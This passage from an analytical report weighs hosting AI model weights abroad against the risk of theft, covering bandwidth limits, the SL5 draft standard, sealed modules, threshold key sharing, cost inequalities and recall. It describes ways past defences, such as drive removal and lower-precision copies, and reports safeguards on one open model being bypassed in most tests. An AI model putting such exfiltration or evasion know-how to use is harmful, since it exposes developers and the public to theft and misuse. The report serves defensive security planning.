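The start-up check can also fail in a crisis. The services that validate the chips belong to NVIDIA and Intel, both American companies. If someone cut the cables out of Luxembourg, or Washington ordered the two companies to stop providing them, a machine already running would probably continue, because attestation typically happens only once, at start-up. But it might fail to get its key after the next power cut. An owner whose machines won't restart offline needs its own checking service that works from stored certificates.

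### Slowing down a theft

A thief who gets past all this still has to move a very large file. Sending out one terabyte takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. If a hardware device limits the site's outgoing traffic to the lower speed, the security team has about three months to notice a theft instead of about two hours. The device's main advantage over alarms is that it works even if nobody has spotted the intruder.

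Such a slow line can still serve many users, because text is compact. If a token takes about 4 bytes, 1 megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens per second. The vLLM project reported 118 tokens per second for each user of Kimi K3, so the line could deliver about 260 answers at once, or somewhat fewer with encryption and formatting. That could be enough for a small ministry. At 10 megabits per second, the line could deliver ten times as many, but stealing the weights would take only nine days.

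The method depends on the model being much larger than the answers it has to send, so it works badly for small models. A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each is a 4-gigabyte file, which would take about nine hours to send over the slower line. A thief might also accept a less precise copy of a large model, since halving the bits per weight halves the transfer time.

A limit on the cable also doesn't stop anyone from carrying a drive out of the door. At a foreign site, the owner would have to put the device that limits the cable in a room that the host's staff can't enter alone, because otherwise the staff could connect another cable. And the limit does little to prevent imitation. In the 93 days it would take to send the weights out, the same line could carry up to 250 billion tokens of answers, which is plenty of training material for a rival model.

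### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The most detailed public plan for combining these measures is the standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group working on the highest of RAND's five security levels. This preliminary draft, version 0.1, mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The group wants leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it plans for attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with budgets of up to $1 billion.

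The draft describes an isolated network for developing and using the most sensitive models. This network contains "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks for the machines that need direct access to the weights. Software must be tested and signed before it can run in an enclave. The table lists the main requirements. Its right-hand column is an inference, because the draft doesn't discuss foreign sites in this detail.

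| Requirement in the draft | What it would mean for a site abroad |
|---|---|
| Each weight enclave is in a single facility, with no direct network link to another enclave | The site needs a complete enclave of its own and can't borrow accelerators from home |
| No connection to outside networks | Users at home can't reach the model over the internet |
| A hardware limit on traffic leaving the enclave | The owner has to install the device and keep the host away from it |
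| Encrypted physical media for transfers above that limit | Each new model arrives by courier |
| Secure-facility construction, with unbroken walls, interlocking doors and shielding against radio leaks | The owner probably needs a new or rebuilt room, and has to supervise local builders |
| Vetted staff, with two authorised people present and an escort for everyone else | The owner has to vet people under another country's laws, or send its own |
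| Tamper-resistant accelerators that run only signed code | The owner has to wait for better chips, as it would at home |

A site that relied on couriers would need only about four deliveries a year to keep up with a developer like Moonshot, which released a successor to K3 after about three months.

The requirements for buildings and people are harder to meet abroad. The construction rules come from American standards for rooms that handle secret intelligence. The United States has such rooms in its embassies, so they can be built abroad, but an embassy has its own guards and the host country's police are not allowed to enter. A rented room in a commercial data centre has less protection. Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg, for example, presumes Estonia's consent for Luxembourg's officials to enter during a fire. Under the draft, anyone without the highest clearance needs a continuous escort,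 so the Estonian staff would have to accompany the firefighters or break the rule.

Under the draft, people with that clearance are screened again every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues admit that private companies can do only limited vetting, and say developers may need a government's help. A developer abroad might need help from two governments, one of which could be the government it is worried about.

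The draft doesn't specify which countries a facility may be in. It allows the network to span distant sites, and gives San Francisco as an example of a remote office. It mentions other countries only in a list of open questions, which includes how to set equivalent screening standards for people who aren't American citizens and for international offices. No clause forbids a site in Luxembourg, but that doesn't amount to permission, since the draft may simply not cover the subject yet.

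The ban on outside connections is the main obstacle to a hot replica. The draft is written for a company that uses its most powerful models internally, mainly for AI research, on a network with no publicly accessible parts. Officials in Tallinn could use a model in Luxembourg only if their own offices joined that network. They would need equally secure rooms and an encrypted link with at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even such a link could withstand an attack by a state over long distances.

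A government could equip one crisis room in this way, but not every permit office. A service that ordinary civil servants can reach from their desks will be less secure than SL5, wherever it is hosted. A cold copy fits the draft much better, because it needs no users or network, and the draft already provides for moving encrypted drives between sites.

Under the draft, each organisation chooses its own traffic limit. Thiergart and colleagues suggest staying under it by processing answers inside the enclave, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before the answer leaves. This saves bandwidth and gives an imitator less to learn from.

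### Sealed modules and scrambled memory

Better hardware could close some of the gaps in commercial chips. Gekker and colleagues propose a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would hold a model's weights and do all computation on them inside. The banking industry already uses similar devices to guard cryptographic keys, but those contain fairly simple chips, and this one would need a full AI accelerator.

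The main advantage would be simplicity. Gekker and colleagues say that even the best confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. Their module would have no general-purpose operating system. It would accept questions and return answers, with no command for reading out the weights, and it could erase its secrets if someone tried to open it. This would be close to ideal for a developer that doesn't trust the owner of the building.

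No complete module exists yet. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that casings able to resist a powerful state would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect a complete module to take several years. They suggest aiming for a loss of speed below 10%. They acknowledge that someone could still train an imitation of the model on the module's answers.

The module might be awkward as a backup. One version of the design stores the weights in memory that can be written only once, so each new release would presumably need new hardware. A device that erases itself when it detects tampering might also do so during an earthquake or a careless move, when the owner needs the backup. The owner would have to keep an encrypted copy outside the module as well, and would again have to decide where to keep the key.

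CloakLM is cheaper and works on existing chips. Serving software normally keeps a model's weights in large, orderly blocks, so a thief who copies the raw contents of an accelerator's memory can work out how the pieces fit together. CloakLM scatters the pieces and can rearrange them while the model runs. In tests, Jain and colleagues took about eight hours to rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model from copied memory. With CloakLM, they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time.

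The measured slowdown was small. Rearranging the weights did not slow the model's answers if the program did it at most about once every 1,000 steps. Each rearrangement took about 1.5 seconds per accelerator. Filling the connection to the accelerator with decoy traffic, a further protective measure, added 9 seconds to the loading time of a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 seconds for one with 30 billion. These models are far smaller than K3, so the delays for a leading model are uncertain.

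CloakLM's main weakness for hosting abroad is that it assumes the server's operating system and administrators are trustworthy. A host that runs the server could look up where the pieces are. CloakLM would therefore suit a room like Estonia's in Luxembourg if Estonian staff ran the machines and worried mainly about the surrounding building, but not a service that a local company operates. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, and that someone with unlimited physical control of a device can always recover something.

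### Who should hold the keys

Keeping the decryption keys only at home makes the copy abroad useless if the home site is lost, but sending them with the copy brings the host much closer to having the model. Better chips don't remove this conflict, because somebody must still decide when even a perfect chip may receive the key.

If the key server is in Tallinn, Luxembourg can't start the model by itself, so the arrangement protects well against theft. But a missile that hits the key server, or an invader who switches it off, also disables the backup. A replica that was already running might continue for weeks and then stop permanently after a power cut.

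The owner could instead keep a spare key in a safe in Luxembourg. The copy would survive the loss of Tallinn, but the host could decrypt it by opening one safe or getting the help of one employee, whom a judge could call as a witness. Keeping the spare key in a third country is better, because the host would have the file but not the key. A thief could still steal the key from that one place, though, and its only custodian may refuse to hand it over.

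Security guidelines tend to favour theft protection over continuity. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND asks that the key that encrypts the weights be generated and stored inside the protected hardware at the two highest security levels. If operators followed this literally, a copy would depend on particular machines, and nobody could decrypt it if those machines were destroyed. A copy meant for emergencies therefore needs a second way to decrypt it, which a thief could also target.

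The developer and the customer also want different things. In NVIDIA's design for running closed models on customers' own machines, updated in June 2026, the model provider controls the keys. This should reassure an American developer worried about theft. But if a ministry wants insurance against an American order, someone Washington can't command must be able to start the model. Gekker and colleagues say the hardware vendor usually controls the keys by default, and advise deciding early who should control them.

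A developer and a ministry can compromise by dividing the key. In threshold key sharing, a computer splits the key into several shares and gives each to a different custodian. A chosen number of shares can rebuild the key, and fewer shares reveal nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

Splitting a key among five custodians so that any three can recover it relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the key is 7. The computer chooses a random curve that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 2x + x², and gives the custodians the points (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) and (5, 42). Any three of them can work out the curve and read off the 7. Two of them can't, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through their two points. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around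 like a clock, so that two points don't make any key likelier than another.

Suppose that each custodian has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, and that a thief needs three shares. The chance that at least three of the five are compromised is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five custodians are compromised. The same sum gives the chance of losing access if each custodian has a 5% chance of being unavailable, because the owner is locked out when three or more of the five are missing. If a single custodian held the whole key, the chance of each failure would be 5%. Requiring more shares to recover the key makes compromise less likely but loss of access more likely.

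| Shares needed, out of five | Chance that the key leaks | Chance of losing access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

An owner that fears losing access more than theft could require two shares to rebuild the key, and one that fears theft more could require four. A leaked key is harmless until the thief also has the encrypted file.

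These figures depend heavily on the custodians being independent. If three of the five work in Tallinn, an invasion could remove all three in a day. With a 1% chance of such an event, the chance of losing access rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. A single flaw could also compromise three custodians who keep their shares in the same brand of safe or on the same company's cloud. The owner should spread the shares across countries and organisations, so that no single government can collect three or withhold three. Some of the custodians could be states.

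The custodians also need a safe place to combine their shares. If they do it on an ordinary laptop, whoever controls the laptop gets the whole key. It is better for each custodian to check the attestation report and then send a share directly into the protected machine, so that no person sees the complete key. The SL5 draft similarly requires two people to approve sensitive operations on weights or keys, and suggests enforcing this by dividing the secret between them. The American government guidance it builds on warns organisations to consider the risks of needing two approvals when a response is urgent. Reaching three custodians during a war would be even harder, so they should practise the procedure.

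To replace a custodian, the owner can issue five new shares of the same key without encrypting the file again, but three former custodians who kept their old shares could still rebuild the key years later. The owner therefore has to make sure that custodians destroy their old shares, or encrypt the file with a new key and delete every old copy. The second option fails if the host has secretly kept an old copy.

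Threshold sharing protects the stored file but not a running model. The machine running it holds the whole key and the decrypted weights, so a thief who breaks in doesn't need the custodians. The custodians can only refuse the next start. An owner could strengthen this control by having the machine shut down every week and require three new approvals to restart. In peacetime, the custodians could then withdraw the model within days, but if a war kept three of them out of reach for more than a week, the ministry would lose its backup.

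## Weighing continuity against theft

An owner that adds a copy abroad becomes less likely to lose the system but more likely to have it stolen. Whether the copy is worth having depends on how much each probability changes and how much harm each event would do.

### One inequality for both risks

An extra copy is worth having when:

fall in the chance of losing the system × cost of losing it > rise in the chance of theft × cost of theft

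In the earlier examples, a single site had a 1.5% yearly chance of destruction, and adding a fairly risky second site in a distant country cut the chance of losing every copy to 0.1%. That drop of 1.4 percentage points counts every surviving copy, including any left without chips, power or a connection. If the surviving copy takes over successfully seven times in ten, the chance of losing the service falls by about 1 point. The risk of theft changed much more, rising by 9.8 points when a foreign site with a 10% yearly risk was added to a home site with a 2% risk.

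On these figures, the copy is worth having only if losing the system would cost at least about ten times as much as its theft. If a theft would do $100 million of damage, losing the system would have to cost at least about $1 billion.

All of these numbers are illustrative, so it's more useful to see which inputs move the answer.

| What changes | Fall in the chance of loss (points) | Rise in the chance of theft (points) | How many times as costly as theft the loss must be |
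|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 9.8 | 10 |
| The copy takes over only two times in ten | 0.3 | 9.8 | 35 |
| A war or cutoff that the copy would survive has a 5% yearly chance | 3.9 | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| The foreign site is as secure as the home site (2%) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Both a 5% chance of war or cutoff and a secure foreign site | 3.9 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| The copy is cold and encrypted, and any three of five custodians can rebuild the key | 0.7 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
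| The owner already has both sites and adds a third, secure one | 0.035 | 1.8 | 50 |

Whether a foreign copy is worth having depends mostly on the security of the foreign site and the chance of trouble at home. If both favour the copy, it is worth having even when theft would be nearly twice as bad as loss. The row for the cold copy assumes that a thief needs both the file (10%) and the key (0.12%), and that the owner has only a 50% chance of finding chips in time. Such a copy is worth having unless theft would be about 60 times as bad as loss. A third site is almost never worth adding, because the second has already removed most of the risk of losing the system.

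The two harms also fall on different people. A ministry suffers most if it loses its model, but if someone steals the weights from its server room, the victims could be hospitals and companies anywhere. A ministry that considers only harm to itself will therefore want too many copies, while a developer that does the same will probably allow too few, since it loses little when a foreign permit office stops working.

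### What a thief gains over a free download

A good open-weight model reduces the harm both from the ministry losing its own model and from someone stealing it. The ministry can switch to the open model, and a thief gains less because anyone can already download it. The harm from theft therefore depends on how far open models are behind closed ones.

The best open models currently trail the best closed models in general ability by about three months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compares models of different ages on one index. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka compares only publicly available models, so the lag behind developers' private models is probably longer.

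Other measurements are slightly less favorable to open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months since January 2026, which Epoch AI says is similar to the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks but eight to ten months on eight private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally, so the longer lag may be closer to what a user would notice.

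Skill at cyberattacks is a better guide to the harm from a theft than a general score. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in this skill, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months, using Epoch AI's index.

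These lags can hide a large difference in what models can do. In July, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 just before Moonshot released its weights. In the first test in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a model receives 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome and tries to turn each into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, all for partial progress. It never reached the final stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

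The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no defenders, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The overall estimate of K3's cyber ability is based only on the first test. The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which makes the comparison unfair to K3 as a product, but a thief would also run the closed models without those safeguards.

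In July, then, a thief who took a leading closed model would have gained an ability that no free model had. Within weeks, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that it can build complete attacks on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could in April, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI's researchers also found the model dangerous. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

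Stealing a model's weights does harm mostly by reducing defenders' head start. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had anything comparable. If someone had stolen the weights in April, attackers and defenders would have started at the same time. Stealing the same model in December would help attackers much less, because GLM-5.3 is free. Even with the head start, defenders struggled. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) took October's wave of critical vulnerability disclosures as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise.

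As a rough rule, a thief's advantage lasts for the time open models usually take to catch up, minus the stolen model's age. If catching up takes six months, a thief who takes a model on release day gains six months, and one who takes it five months later gains one. Sending models abroad a few months late therefore makes theft less harmful, with little downside.

Rivals can also catch up cheaply by distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger one's answers. UK AISI paid roughly $85 for each simulated attack in which Claude Opus 4.6 processed 100 million tokens, so 10 billion tokens at the same rate would cost $8,500. Many of those tokens were probably text the model was rereading, which costs less than new answers. A real training set might therefore cost several times as much, which would still be far less than the cost of developing a model from scratch.

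But distillation copies only what the developer lets customers see. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was much weaker at writing exploits than its general ability implied. This is plausible, because closed models refuse many requests for attack code and a rival can't train on answers it never receives. But it is only a hypothesis, and GLM-5.3 somehow acquired the skill soon afterwards. If it is right, stealing the weights would help a rival most with the abilities that safeguards hold back, and least with ordinary writing and coding, which rivals can already copy. The weights would also let a thief see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which is richer training material than the answers alone.

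### Five kinds of model

The inequality gives very different answers for different models. The entries in this table are judgements based on the figures above.

| Model | Cost of losing it | What theft adds | Copy abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | The outage, until someone runs it again | Nothing | Yes |
| Ageing closed model | Mainly the cost of switching | Little after about a year | Usually, cold or independently run |
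| Government model trained on state records | High if all copies are in one place | Access to confidential records | Cold and encrypted |
| Current frontier model | Moderate, since an older model can stand in | Months of advantage for attackers and rivals | Rarely, and only at a very secure site |
| Unreleased model that can automate AI research | Low for the public, which doesn't use it | Possibly a lasting lead | No |

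For an open-weight model, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero because the weights are already public. An intruder could still read a ministry's prompts or tamper with its copy, but that is true of any government server. Renting 16 accelerators to run the copy costs about $420,000 a year. If they lower the chance of losing the service by 1 percentage point, the loss would have to cost at least $42 million to justify the expense. A ministry with less at stake should keep the weights on a drive and arrange to rent chips when it needs them.

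An ageing closed model soon comes close to this. On 1 December, Amazon released the weights of a model called Ergo, which Raschka scores at 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. The American government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 in June. By December, anyone could download a model with the same general score from an American company, although that score doesn't show that Ergo is as good at hacking. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models' performance within a year.

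The same progress makes the copy less valuable to the ministry, because it can switch to the open model too. Suppose switching takes three weeks and each week without the service costs $5 million. Reducing the annual chance of that outage by 1 percentage point is then worth $150,000 a year, which is too little to rent a hot replica but easily enough to pay for a cold one. The developer might still refuse, because an old model can keep earning money and its weights may reveal something about how the company built the next one.

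A government model trained on tax or health records poses a different problem, because open models will never contain the same private records. Models can memorise parts of their training data, and a thief with the weights could question the model for years unnoticed. Encryption helps a great deal, but the records stay sensitive for decades. If a host secretly keeps the encrypted file and the key has a 0.12% chance of leaking each year, there is about a 3.5% chance that the key leaks within 30 years.

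The government may not need to send this model abroad. If it keeps the base model, the training scripts and the records safe, it can train the model again. Estonia already has copies of its main registries in Luxembourg. It would be even simpler to leave the records in a database that the model searches when it answers, so that the weights contain nothing confidential. The ministry could then use an ordinary open-weight model, which doesn't need to be kept secret.

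For a current frontier model, the inequality usually fails. Suppose losing access to the model would cost a ministry $50 million before it could move to an older one. If the foreign site were as secure as the developer's own, losing access would have to cost twice as much as theft for the inequality to hold, so theft could cost at most $25 million. The White House estimated that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack did about $10 billion of damage. If theft raised the probability of another attack on that scale by one percentage point, its expected cost would be $100 million.

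If a developer already serves the model from 20 data centres, one more adds only 1.3 points to the risk of theft, but it also adds little protection against a fire. The new site helps mainly if the customer can run it without the developer's cooperation, and then the developer can no longer watch for theft or misuse. An ambulance service in a country at real risk of invasion might still justify such a site. Most ministries could get nearly the same protection from a model that is six months older.

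An unreleased model that can automate AI research is the clearest case against hosting abroad. The rule about lag does not apply, because it assumes that everyone else catches up, and a thief could use this model to build its successor and stay ahead. No public service depends on the model, and its developer can protect it against fire with a second vault in its own country. Even an encrypted copy abroad is justified only if theft would do at most about 60 times as much harm as loss, so it would not be justified if the ratio for this model were 1,000.

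### What customers do when a developer refuses

A customer refused a copy of the weights will still want AI. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards informal channels, foreign clouds and providers outside Western rules. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is mainly defending open-weight models, but the argument also applies to a ministry that an American developer turns away.

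There is decent evidence that people evade restrictions. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. Neither fact shows that the restrictions made people less safe overall, since nobody counted the people who obeyed and some users will escape oversight under any policy. Gomes says only that restriction "may" displace risks.

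Still, a ministry that is refused can run a model like GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. No developer can then monitor the ministry's users, and someone on the ministry's staff can remove the safeguards. This is a good argument against refusing ordinary government customers, whose permit offices pose little danger anyway.

Gomes's worry about unsupervised settings is a poor argument for giving customers frontier weights. A disconnected copy that the customer runs alone is also an unsupervised setting, and it contains a stronger model. A customer who is turned away gets a model several months behind, and those months are valuable for cyber defence. Gomes's intermediate option, subsidised access to monitored clouds, would keep many customers where someone can audit them. A developer could combine it with an independent copy of an older model.

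Gomes would prefer openness combined with chips that can prove what they are running. That could make wide distribution safer, but older chips lack this feature, so anyone with enough of them could keep using a downloaded model unobserved.

### Control by several governments

The inequality leaves out power. If only one government can run a very capable system, it could use that system against its rivals or its own citizens. Some people want copies or keys abroad to prevent this, and see continuity as a side benefit at most.

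The most detailed proposal is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Nine founding states would develop it together: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches. The stated purpose is to stop the United States from taking sole control once the system exists.

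This is threshold key sharing with nine states as custodians, six of which must combine their parts to recover the key. If each state independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that a thief can collect six parts is about one in a million. If each also has a 5% chance of being unavailable, the chance that at least four are unavailable, which would lock everyone out, is 0.06%. Both risks are much lower than with five custodians.

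The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to block any major decision, but the rule for decryption counts states. American negotiators would surely notice that six other founders, with half the chips, could decrypt a model that Washington had voted not to deploy. Sharing the key doesn't protect a running model, so only the kill switches guard against a government that seizes a working data centre, and they are bad for continuity. If any of nine leaders could shut the system down alone, and each had a 2% yearly chance of doing so by mistake or under pressure, the chance of a shutdown in a given year would be 17%.

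Forethought presents the plan as a work in progress, says its specifics are almost certainly off, and proposes the encryption only if it is technically feasible. It also lists weaker information security as a possible drawback, because more parties would be involved. *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, a discussion of the satellite consortium that inspired the plan, questions whether preventing the spread of the technology is the right aim, and notes that countries inside a joint project have less reason to build and perhaps publish a rival model.

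Two other proposals differ on how widely to spread the weights. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a US-led allied project could send trained weights to licensed companies or agencies in each participating country, if security was good enough to resist state espionage. Each country would then have a working model in an emergency, but its government could also misuse it. Conjecture's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* would instead confine the world's advanced AI research to one very secure facility. Thieves would then have a single target, and the host country would be strongly tempted to seize the facility.

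A state that holds one-ninth of an encrypted file can't run the model on its own. If South Korea were invaded, it would have to persuade five other founders before the model could restart. Shared custody is therefore a bad way to keep an ambulance service running, though it makes sense for stopping one government from controlling a dangerous system. That purpose may justify sending parts of the fifth kind of model abroad even when continuity doesn't.

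### Recalling a model and inspecting its copies

The other omission is that developers sometimes need to withdraw a model. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 everywhere on the day of the June order because it controlled every copy. UK AISI points out that a developer that releases a model's weights openly permanently loses the ability to withdraw the model, monitor its use or repair its safeguards. An independent copy in a foreign ministry falls between these two cases, because the developer knows where the copy is and has a contract but has to ask the ministry to stop using it.

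The chance of a complete recall falls quickly as more parties hold copies. Suppose each independent holder has a 95% chance of promptly obeying a request to stop. The chance that all of them do is 77% with five holders and 36% with twenty. A partial recall is still useful if the model tends to misread tax forms, but much less so if it can help someone attack a power grid.

This conflict is hard to avoid, because any mechanism that can recall a copy can also cut off the customer. Both sides might accept a shared switch. For example, the contract could give the developer, the customer and an outside safety institute one vote each, and require two votes to stop the copy. Washington then couldn't stop the model just by giving orders to the developer, and the customer couldn't keep a demonstrably dangerous model running if the other two voted to stop it. The institute would have to be outside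 both countries' control, and the hardware would have to enforce the vote.

Copies also complicate any international agreement to limit AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how states could check one another's compliance. Counting chips is feasible now, since inspectors can visit a data centre and install cameras. Monitoring every running copy of a model is much harder because inspectors have to know about all of them. They suggest that a promising approach is to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitor it closely. Concentrating computing power also reduces the number of governments that need to cooperate.

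The weight given to theft and misuse should depend on how dangerous one expects AI to become. Barnett and Scher (2025), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the present course is highly likely to end in catastrophe, including human extinction. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical ability to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. They rate the risk of misuse as high if governments carry on much as they do today and low if governments can impose a halt. Anyone who agrees with them should oppose almost every independent copy of a frontier model. Someone who thinks the main danger is a hostile government cutting off the AI that hospitals depend on will reach the opposite conclusion.

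Defenders of copies abroad can reasonably argue that involving several states can also provide more inspectors. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), governments acting together can share certification bodies, recognise one another's cryptographic attestations and see cross-border use that no single regulator can. A declared copy in Luxembourg, with chips that report what they run, could be easier to check than a secret one in the developer's own country. This argument applies only to copies that their holders declare, in states that have joined the agreement.

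Data embassies would need different treaties to allow international inspections. The rule that keeps Luxembourg's officials out of Estonia's server room would also keep Luxembourg from letting in international inspectors. Estonia could consent to a visit, but it could also refuse one when other states were most suspicious. A treaty for hosting advanced models could give named inspectors a right to examine the chips and the logs, without access to the records or the weights.
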